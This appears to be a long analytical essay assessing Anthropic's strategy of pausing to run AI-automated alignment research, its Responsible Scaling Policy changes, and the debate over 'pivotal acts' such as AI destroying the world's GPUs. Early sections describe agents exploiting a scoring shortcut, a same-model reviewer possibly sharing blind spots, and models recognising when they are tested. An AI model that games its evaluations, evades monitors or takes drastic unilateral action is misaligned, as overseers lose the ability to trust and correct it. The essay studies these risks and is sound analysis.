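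That is fairly reassuring about current models, but the 39 cases are only those the reviewer caught. The reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. It also relied partly on their written reasoning, which may soon reveal less. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, as a more determined agent might.

Wen and colleagues had a subtler problem on the mathematics test, where their agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. This let them score well without learning anything about supervision. The researchers recognised the shortcut because they understood the problem. On a problem that nobody understands yet, researchers could mistake a shortcut for a breakthrough. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. If people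 have to design the tests, thousands of agents could spend much of a pause waiting for them.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the process that produced it. AI can help people judge the research itself, but he finds it hard to see how it could help average online gig workers evaluate new work in string theory. To judge the process, people would study how the AI behaves and what happens inside it. But some models recognise when they are being tested, and the tools for studying their internals sometimes misread them.

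Carlsmith's essay also suggests using AI to improve these checks, since it could do a huge amount of that work. A company could start its AI on problems with checkable answers, use the results to build better checks, and then give it harder problems. This seems the most sensible way to spend a pause. But each round depends on the one before, so the company can't do them all at once.

### Work that nobody can hurry

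Suppose AI makes most of a research programme k times as fast, but a share s of the work still takes as long as before. The programme then takes this fraction of its original time:

s + (1 − s)/k

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a programme that would take two years without AI.

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | AI does the rest 20 times as fast | AI does the rest 100 times as fast |
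|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 months | 1 week |
| 5% | 2.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 25% | 6.9 months | 6.2 months |
| 50% | 12.6 months | 12.1 months |

If even 5% of the work can't be sped up by AI, the programme won't fit into a one-month pause, however many agents the company runs. Large training runs, long experiments and meetings where people decide whether to believe a result could easily make up more than 5%.

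Some people think most of the work is slow. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a 2025 essay, attributes to Anthropic a plan much like the one CA23 infers, including a brief slowdown before superintelligence. It draws on the alignment researcher Nate Soares's argument that certain kinds of research need one person to think deeply for a long time and connect many ideas, which has historically taken decades. On this view, aligning a superintelligence might take 10 to 30 years. The writer thinks even a 15% chance of this would make it crazy to race as Anthropic does.

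Zac Hatfield-Dodds, on the Anthropic side of that argument, agreed that a 15% chance would matter but put the chance of needing a pause of ten years or more at about 5%, and later at 2% to 5%. He said he might give a much higher probability to a weaker claim, that alignment will take some years of sequential research with models stronger than the current ones. If the weaker claim is true, a late pause would be too short, because no American company has a lead of years over anyone.

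AI might also shorten the deep thinking. A model that could do Soares' kind of research ten times as fast as a person would finish ten years of work in one. But people find this kind of work hardest to check, and if they insisted on understanding each step before the next, the research would again move only as fast as they could follow it.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee speaking for himself, argues more hopefully in the same essay that nobody has to align an immensely powerful AI in one go. Perhaps an AI with an IQ of 150 can help align one with an IQ of 155, which can then help align one with an IQ of 160. This would only have to continue until AI was strong enough to stop others from building something reckless, after which there would be more time.

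The test with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was roughly one step of this kind, and it went well. But a plan with many steps needs each one to go very well. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%.

Thomas's argument also suggests spreading the lead across several steps, since people would need time at each one to check the new model before relying on it to align the next. In CA23's account, Anthropic spends its whole lead at one level of capability, then has to get through the remaining steps without a lead over its competitors. If it kept some of the lead for those steps, the main pause would be even shorter.

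### Weeks, months or years?

In a passage of his second essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small". The choices he has in mind include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing as well as the industry-wide waiting period, so he isn't claiming that one short pause would be enough.

Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the idea that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he disagrees with Amodei about later systems.

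Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They don't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems.

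Amodei's "very small" is hard to reconcile with even the lower of Hatfield-Dodds' estimates. If there is a 2% to 5% chance that alignment needs a pause of a decade or more, a plan with only short pauses will be inadequate in 2% to 5% of cases, not counting accidents, theft or a badly judged limit. Some of those cases might still end well through luck. But 2% would be a very high risk for a power station, and the possible result here is human extinction.

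A pause can still be worth taking even if it doesn't guarantee success. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that even limited or temporary success in holding AI back can make a significant difference. He also writes that time matters even if AI does all the alignment work. If every company races to build a lead that it can later use to pause, none of them may get much of a lead. Carlsmith, who speaks for himself, not Anthropic, therefore favours some form of collective restraint where feasible.

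The 2026 experiments support the optimists on bad behaviour that a company can already measure, where a few weeks of automated research could achieve what would once have taken a large team many months. They give much less reason to expect quick progress on problems that nobody can measure yet. A month would be a good amount of time to fix known faults in the next model, but very little to establish that a superintelligence had no unknown ones.

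### What would the 14-day waits add up to?

Anthropic's new waiting period spreads the delay over successive models instead of taking it all at once. Häggström tried to work out how much time this would gain. He assumes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. It waits 14 days after each:

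6 × 14 = 84 days

That is less than three months, and he can hardly find words for how inadequate he thinks it is.

The sum is right, but the result depends on the assumptions. Häggström says himself that six generations may be far too many. With three, the total falls to 42 days, and with twelve it rises to 168. He also assumes that progress stops completely during each wait. But research with older models continues, so a 14-day wait should cost Anthropic less than 14 days. More generally:

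total delay = number of generations × length of the wait × share of progress lost during the wait

| Generations | All progress stops | Half of progress stops | A third of progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 days | 21 days | 14 days |
| 6 | 84 days | 42 days | 28 days |
| 12 | 168 days | 84 days | 56 days |

Lifland's four-week estimate for the automation of nearly all white-collar work matches the figure for six generations with a third of progress lost, although Häggström counts to a different and probably later point. Häggström's 84 days therefore look generous to Anthropic unless there are many more generations than he expects.

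Häggström's third assumption is that delaying Anthropic delays the whole world, as if nobody else could reach the same point first. If Anthropic is three weeks ahead of OpenAI and each wait delays it by the full 14 days, two waits put it a week behind. The remaining waits would then slow Anthropic without slowing the most advanced AI. The waits can delay the danger only if the other leading companies wait too.

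Häggström also compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei's new offer amounts to slowing down to 85. This understates the offer. Adding 84 days to a journey cuts the average speed from 90 to 85 only if the journey would have taken almost four years. The speed falls to about 73 if the six generations would have taken one year, and to 45 if they would have taken 84 days. But even at 45 km/h the car would still reach the edge, and Häggström thinks the driver should stop.

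Amodei calls the 14 days "a first small step" and wants waits of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. On Häggström's assumptions, six of these longer waits would add 12 to 18 months, which is much more useful but still well short of the many years that the AI Futures Project thinks necessary. To gain five years, the industry would need about 20 generations with a 90-day wait after each, or about 130 with a 14-day wait.

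## Would Anthropic stop when the time came?

CA23 groups criticisms of the decision-making behind the strategy separately, and the decision to pause is probably the hardest in the plan. When it had to decide, Anthropic would have the world's best model, with a lead of a few weeks, and its researchers would be working faster than ever. The case for stopping would rest on an estimate of what the next model might do.

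### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic once had a rule for this situation. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk that specified the safeguards needed at each level of AI capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if AI advanced faster than the company could meet its own safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

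Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that rule on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explains there that the old policy applied whatever other companies did, which could backfire. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. By its own account, Anthropic dropped the promise before facing this situation, because the situation looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

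The new policy still has some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| If Anthropic's safeguards aren't good enough and... | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| it is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
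| every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| a careless rival is close | Pause | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's promise for when it is clearly ahead is very close to the second stage of CA23's plan. Anthropic says it will delay development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It would use its lead for safety work and resume development when the lead ran out, even if that work was unfinished. CA23 inferred this from Anthropic's conduct, but the company had put much of it in writing nine months earlier. The written promise is better evidence for CA23's reading than any delay Anthropic has made so far, although the policy doesn't mention racing to the limit of control beforehand or a pivotal act afterwards.

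Anthropic is unlikely to have to keep this promise, the only one it has made to pause on its own. The promise applies only if the company has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". CA23 estimates that the lead is under a month. If that is right, a competitor will almost certainly have such a model soon, and the pause would not begin.

The promise about careful rivals is also hard to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. Suppose three competitors are close to building a highly capable model, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its safeguards are strong. The chance that all three can is about 51%, and with five competitors it falls to about 33%.

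The remaining case, probably the most likely one, is a close race with at least one rival that Anthropic doesn't trust. The policy doesn't forbid Anthropic from pausing then. But anyone inside the company who wanted a pause would have to argue for it from scratch, and the policy's introduction already contains the argument against pausing.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. The change may also have made it harder to get commitments from others. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

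Anthropic could reply that if it would have abandoned the promise in a close race anyway, it was more honest to say so in February than to let governments and other companies rely on a pause that would never come. The new policy also requires regular public reports on the risks of its models, which makes it easier for outsiders to check what the company does.

But a promise can change what a company does even if the company could break it. If Anthropic had abandoned the pledge in the last weeks of the race, with a dangerous model already running, it would have caused a scandal. Employees might have resigned, and regulators would have noticed. Dropping the pledge when nothing depended on it did Anthropic much less harm, and the company can now continue in a close race without breaking a promise.

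### A policy that keeps changing

The new policy may soon change too. Anthropic revised it four more times between 24 February and 8 July, about once every five weeks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the argument against a unilateral commitment almost word for word. Under the February version, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give advance notice.

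Some revisions have loosened the rules. The 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it had decided that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't require the stricter safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company loosened a rule because the danger was smaller than it had thought or because the rule was inconvenient.

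The threshold that matters most for a pause is the one for AI that does AI research, and Anthropic has rewritten that too. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Since July, there have been two ways to cross it. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for progress to reach double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

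Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which more computing power and better methods together make AI training nine times as effective. A company progressing at double that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

If Anthropic's index scores track the policy's measure of progress, METR's October estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate would mean a 65-fold gain in a year, with a range from 27-fold to about 470-fold. Since METR also credited AI with most of the speedup, Anthropic may have already crossed its own threshold or may be just short of it. Either conclusion is defensible, and Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met.

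### Who would decide, and how quickly?

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's own experts draft each risk report and other employees review it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development should go ahead. They tell the board and the trust what they decided.

The board and the trust must explicitly approve a decision to proceed only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in it. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. An executive who wants to continue can therefore either say that the risk is low and decide with one colleague, or admit that it is high and ask the board and the trust for permission. The rule sensibly gives the most worrying decisions more scrutiny, but it also makes it easier to proceed for executives who say the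 risk is low.

Under the policy, the trust can also rule that a published risk report is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge. If the report covers a highly capable model, Anthropic must then get an external review. The trust's influence on the board is more important. Anthropic said in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. That majority could replace a chief executive who refused to pause, but this would take time, and the directors would first have to learn of a reason to object.

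The arrangement's main weakness is delay. Risk reports come out every three to six months. If Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of the risks. External reviewers get a report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust decide, but doesn't promise to.

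If Anthropic's lead is 25 days, a rival could catch up before the outside reviewers finish reading. The METR staff now embedded at the company might notice a problem sooner, but they can only report it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would almost certainly decide whether to stop, with whatever advice they could get in a few days.

Employees could still object. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with its regular-clearance staff, accepts anonymous complaints that it has broken the policy, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. These measures meet two parts of McKee's test for control, that somebody can notice a problem and object to it, but they don't give employees the power to halt anything.

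### Why careful people might carry on

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left in the late summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes sincere and altruistic people who find it very hard to choose anything that might put the company behind. If you think your company will do more good with AI than its competitors, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for decisions that risked losing ground.

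In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. This fits a quotation collected by rahulxyz, in which Amodei once told a podcast "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models much bigger than other organisations' models. In 2024, LessWrong users were already asking how the release of Claude 3 was consistent with such statements.

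Each step in that history could have been taken in good faith. For a lab that already does capability research, staying near the frontier is a small change, and moving from there to the front is another. A plan to pause later is easy to weaken in the same way. A lab that planned to stop at one model can decide to stop at the next instead, because the next will be much better at alignment research, and that argument for delaying the pause will be just as strong when the next model arrives.

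Zarkesh's most useful point is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals. It wants to be in front largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to be there. If its staff judged OpenAI more charitably, they would find it harder to justify their own speed.

This attitude affects both of the policy's main promises to delay. A company that thinks its rivals are reckless will rarely find "strong evidence" that all of them are careful. It will also be reluctant to spend its lead on a pause, since every day of the pause brings those rivals closer.

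Small biases can add up. Suppose Anthropic would pause if it put the risk of losing control above 10%, and someone with no stake in the decision would estimate the risk at 16%. The researchers who draft the report give the company the benefit of a few doubts and lower the figure by a fifth, to 12.8%. The reviewers do the same and get 10.2%, and then the executives do and get 8.2%. The company carries on, though nobody has lied or even been unreasonable. If the reviewers had corrected the figure to 16%, the executives would have reached 12.8% and the company would have paused. In this invented example, one group willing to be unpopular can change the outcome.

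*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* also expresses a suspicion that Anthropic employees have biased reasons for thinking the risk is low. But its author has argued with them for years and found it harder than expected to make a decisive case. The employees may be biased, but they may also have a point, and accusing them of motivated reasoning does not show that their estimate is wrong.

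Zarkesh is only one witness, and someone who left over doubts about the company will naturally remember the evidence for those doubts. But the letter also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for embedding outside evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving researchers to safety. Anyone who claims that Anthropic can't make sacrifices has to explain those decisions.

### What shareholders add

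Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, recalls being slow to see Anthropic as a serious business because it looked like a more cautious, less commercial OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company that by the end of November was public, worth about $1 trillion, and losing some of the allies who had helped build it.

At that valuation, a 10% fall in the share price would cost shareholders about $100 billion, more than the $81 billion that the listing raised. Employees who own stock would lose money, including many of the people who would draft and review the risk reports. Those who expect to give their shares to charity would also have an altruistic reason to mind the loss.

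Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it more freedom to pause than an ordinary company has. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. They could defend a pause on those grounds, but the company's legal form doesn't require one. They could probably defend carrying on too, by arguing that the public is safer with Anthropic in front.

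Anthropic also had to file an S-1 registration statement before it sold shares to the public. Companies use the form to disclose anything that could seriously damage buyers' investment, which would include a decision to stop developing AI. A clear warning in an S-1 gives a company some protection, because investors can't easily claim they were surprised by a risk it disclosed. The warning wouldn't stop them from selling their shares or pressing the board to reverse the decision.

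Shareholders might also be able to weaken the trust. The 2023 announcement described a safeguard that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This was a reasonable precaution against trustees who behaved badly when a few founders, employees and early investors held most of the stock. If a similar provision still applies, new shareholders who care mainly about returns could eventually use it too.

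Investors bid up Anthropic's shares on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. But they may have seen a delay to one model as prudent management, especially after a summer of break-ins. In a real pause, Anthropic would halt all capability work while a rival caught up, for reasons it might have to keep partly secret, and the shares would probably not rise.

Anthropic could still resist this pressure. Thompson argues that its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to challenge even the US government. Mowshowitz credits it with a unique governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, though he still thinks the culture inadequate. A company that confident could defy its shareholders if its leaders believed they had to, but the main effect of the listing is to make them less likely to believe that.

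### Waiting for the others

In its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic favours having the option to slow down, but would rather do so with several other leading companies than alone. This fits the February policy. If the others agree, it is a better plan than CA23's, because the careful companies could slow down without losing their leads over each other.

Still, a company that will stop only if others do may never stop. Three companies might all prefer a joint pause to a race, yet keep going because each is waiting for firm evidence that the other two mean it. One of them has to take a risk first, for example by stopping briefly or by disclosing information that would let the others check what it is doing.

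Zarkesh thinks OpenAI recently took such a risk by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and are among the industry's most closely guarded figures. Companies could use them to agree on a pace of development, since falling losses generally mean more capable models. But losses are a rough guide to danger at best, and OpenAI may have picked a measure that suits it. Zarkesh worries that every possible measure has flaws like these, so Anthropic will always have a reasonable objection and may not be able to tell whether it is objecting on the merits or because it would fall behind.

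EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15 and separate from the safeguards for any particular model. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company will also have to decide in January whether its safety progress is good enough to end the pretraining delay. The framework would be more reassuring if it explained what would be good enough.

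### Soares and the Center for AI Safety

So8res is the username of Nate Soares, the researcher who thinks some alignment problems need decades of thought. In his November essay, he writes that the heads of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, then excuse building it by saying they can't stop its development and can race more safely than their competitors. He argues that this excuse comes with a duty to change the situation that forces the choice, and that Anthropic has not met it.

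Amodei's second essay, published 11 days later, partly meets this demand. In it, he asks for laws that would slow every leading company, including his own, which is an attempt to change the circumstances. But Soares demands that Anthropic do everything in its power, and Zarkesh's letter suggests that it has done less. Zarkesh thinks the company's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and of China have hindered cooperation. If so, Anthropic has helped sustain the race that it gives as its reason for not stopping.

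Soares also finds the company's public communications "slimy". One example is Amodei's September interview with Anderson Cooper, in which he changed the subject to Jacob Coxon and insisted that Coxon's warnings weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. People say clumsy things on television, and one evasive answer is weak evidence about how Amodei would handle a dangerous model. But it matters because the board, the trust and the government would all depend partly on his description of the risk.

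On 18 November, a day before Soares's post, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86*. Some of the signers are accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They presumably don't share the safety researchers' reasons, so the number of signatures is better evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic than of why they do.

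Anthropic's policy answers criticism about the pledge by arguing that stopping alone could leave the least careful companies in charge. This is a decent argument against an open-ended halt, but a much weaker one against a pause that ends before anyone catches up. Anthropic implicitly concedes this in what it promises to do when it is clearly ahead. It could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for, say, two weeks, which would hardly have put another company in charge of the industry.

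Amodei objects to full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic doesn't have yet. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic is racing to build what it warns against only if the company can stop before partial self-improvement becomes full. METR's figures suggest that Anthropic is already some way towards full self-improvement, and the 14-day wait is the only measure to slow its own research that it has announced for every future frontier model.

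### What would make Amodei stop?

Amodei has directly answered the charge that Anthropic would never stop, saying that it would if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. There's no particular reason to doubt his sincerity, but CA23's plan needs Anthropic to stop while it still believes that AI can be built safely, because otherwise there would be no point in spending the pause on alignment research. His promise leaves open what would make Anthropic pause in that situation.

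Amodei's view of AI also makes his condition hard to meet. He thinks that a roll of the dice with fixed odds is "fundamentally the wrong way" to see the risk, since developers and governments can change the odds through their choices. Almost any bad news about a model fits that view. If a test went badly, he could conclude that the next model needed better training or closer monitoring, and he might be right every time. He would have to see many such failures before he decided that AI could not be built safely at all, and a company with a lead of a few weeks doesn't have time for that.

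In the same essay, Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will shelve it after a warning sign, by choice or because somebody makes them. On the present evidence, Anthropic is willing to hold models back for a few weeks when it has a specific fault to fix, and sometimes when it doesn't. It would probably do so again after a serious scare. Nobody currently requires a long pause, and without a requirement Anthropic is much less likely to begin one when everything seems to be working and a rival is three weeks behind.

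## What is the final gamble, and who could justify it?

Suppose Anthropic pauses, the research goes well, and a rival is about to catch up. In CA23's account, Anthropic would then let its AI systems build stronger ones until it had a superintelligence, and would use it to keep anyone else from causing a catastrophe. The plan needs both steps because a safe superintelligence at Anthropic would not make OpenAI's or China's safe, and a careless competitor could still do terrible damage a few months later.

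The pause makes this last stage harder, because a company that has spent its lead enters it roughly level with its nearest rival. In Alexander's fallback plan, the careful companies release their superintelligence "at the last possible moment" before the others overtake them. If they release it a week before the others catch up, an act that takes a month would still be under way when a rival became able to resist it or try one of its own. Anthropic could hold back part of its lead for this, but by CA23's own estimate the whole lead is under a month.

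### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He originally called an event pivotal if it would make a large difference a billion years later, for good or ill. By late 2021, researchers were using the word only for good events. Preventing every hostile superintelligence would qualify, but curing cancer wouldn't, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, the term caught on around 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

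Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", from his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In it, an AI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend doing this. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would take, and he tests other people's proposals for making AI safe by asking whether they would work on an AI that could do it.

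### Why one actor might act for everyone

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a time limit. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expected that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. If the most powerful actors all agreed to hold back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere.

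The leader also couldn't just build something weak and harmless. He writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent a reckless company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that whoever has powerful AI must use it to stop the others while there are still few of them.

Some arithmetic shows the force of this. If each of n developers has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

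1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer has a 10% chance of causing disaster, the combined risk is 47% for the leader and five followers, and 88% for twenty developers. Even at 2% each, the combined risk for twenty developers is 33%. Someone who believed the 47% figure could sensibly prefer a pivotal act with a 30% chance of ending in disaster.

Yudkowsky would accept much worse odds than that. He writes that he would take an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks everyone will probably die otherwise. CA23's word "gamble" is hardly a criticism to someone who believes that, but the same bet would be monstrous for someone who puts the risk of everyone dying otherwise at 5%.

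### Critch's case against planning one

The calculation leaves out anybody else who might stop the followers, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch pointed out in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets enough projects run, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first successful company would therefore have to shut the rest down by force. Before succeeding, it would develop surprising abilities that it could demonstrate to influential people with no stake in the matter, who could then help regulate the industry.

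In the example above, suppose governments have a chance g of stopping the five followers and the leader before any of them does harm. The risk of leaving it to governments is then (1 − g) × 47%. This is lower than the pivotal act's 30% risk if g is more than about 36%, so the pivotal act could be the worse bet even if governments aren't especially competent.

Events since 2022 support Critch a little. In his second essay, Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the rest of the industry. These measures show that governments are paying attention, but the hotline doesn't prevent anyone from training a model.

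Critch is more worried about what happens while a company prepares. The methods he has in mind include hacking competitors' computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running automated media campaigns against them, and threatening them. A company planning such things would have to hire people who could tolerate an "us against the world" attitude. These employees would get on badly with other institutions, and in time with each other. If they got a powerful enough technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

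Employees also change jobs, so competitors would learn of the plan. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to win the race. A safety-minded company could thus make its rivals more dangerous years before it had any means of stopping them.

The intention therefore does its harm early, and any benefit comes late. If a company has a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence first, and its act then has an even chance of working, the plan succeeds in one future out of six. In the other five, it has frightened everybody for nothing, so it is worth having only if the average harm in those futures is less than a fifth of the benefit in the good one.

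In the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, one defender argued that a single team acting alone is much more likely to succeed, because its problem is far easier than getting everyone to cooperate. Another comment held that other players' reactions to the intention far outweigh this advantage. The defender might be right about a secret project years ahead of everyone else, but Anthropic is a famous company with a lead of weeks, so its rivals would have the time and means to react.

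In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch recommends spreading the change over many people and institutions, which takes more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. In the discussion of that piece, Yudkowsky replied by asking what violence countries would face if they refused to have their computers monitored, and who would control the drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, whereas vague proposals sound gentler than they would be in practice.

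That's a fair challenge to anyone who prefers a treaty, since somebody would have to enforce it. But Critch doesn't rule out force. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet. He objects to AI companies planning to do it. Governments can be brutal too, but most have courts, opponents or allies who can obstruct them, whereas a company acting in secret would have made sure nobody could obstruct it.

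A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* has a simpler complaint, that the term nudges people towards heroic actions, which mostly aren't how complex systems become safer. Flying, for example, became safe through decades of crash investigations and dull rules.

### It has to work the first time

An AI that could carry out a pivotal act could also kill everyone, as Yudkowsky himself insists. He argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that a harmless AI could perform and that would still stop every other developer. He thinks that if such an act were possible without a dangerous AI, people could already be doing it. He compares the necessary AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents it.

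Nobody could properly rehearse the final gamble either. A company can train a coding agent on a million programs, and it matters little if most early attempts fail. But Yudkowsky writes that the company wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts at burning the world's GPUs, because people would notice. It would have to train and test its AI on safe tasks, then trust it to behave equally well on an enormous, dangerous one unlike anything it had done before. A pause of a few weeks could establish little about faults that nobody knows how to measure, so it would be a poor basis for that much trust.

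The man who popularised the pivotal act is also one of the harshest critics of anyone likely to attempt it. He thinks the act is necessary, but that nobody is on course to have an AI that could be trusted with it. A company could accept his argument for acting but reject his pessimism about alignment, which is roughly what CA23's plan would require of Anthropic.

### Who would be in charge afterwards?

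One objection to the claim about weak acts is that a country could bomb every advanced chip factory today without AI. Yudkowsky answered that people would rebuild the factories within a generation and the problem would return. The same is true of burning GPUs. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a later forum post, asks what would stop people from building new GPUs, and argues that the idea pays too much attention to hardware and too little to people and power structures.

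For the act to last, somebody would have to spend decades watching the factories, inspecting data centres and punishing anyone who cheated. Another commenter on Critch's post had never understood what the successful team was supposed to do next, since every government on Earth would now consider it an enemy. To survive, the team would need to be able to defeat or intimidate those governments, which would make it a sort of world government that nobody had chosen.

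More likely, the company's own government would step in. If an American company used a superintelligence to attack foreign data centres, it is hard to imagine the president leaving the company in control of it. The company would then have concentrated power in a state instead of in itself, perhaps unintentionally, and other nuclear powers might not wait to see how that state used its new power.

Superintelligence would also weaken an old protection against tyranny. People who want to seize power usually need soldiers, clerks and engineers, and some of these refuse or talk to the newspapers. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes powerful AI as a system that could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed could do the work of ten million people. If the copies were perfectly obedient, whoever gave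 them orders would need hardly any human cooperation.

Money makes this worse. So8res asks whether it changes the morality of building a technology that threatens everyone "if you get paid billions of dollars along the way". A company that carried out a pivotal act by shutting down every other AI project to save the world would have an extreme conflict of interest, because it would also gain the most valuable monopoly in history. Even its own staff might find it hard to tell whether they had acted to save the world or to gain the monopoly.

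### Are people too immoral to be left in charge?

One of CA23's defences of Anthropic's strategy is that "modern-day humans are not that moral, which plausibly motivates Anthropic accruing power". The claim about our morality is easy to accept. Many past societies practised slavery and thought it normal, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right. Future people may well be horrified by factory farming, for instance. A superintelligence that carried out the wishes of today's rulers, or even today's majority, could make such mistakes permanent.

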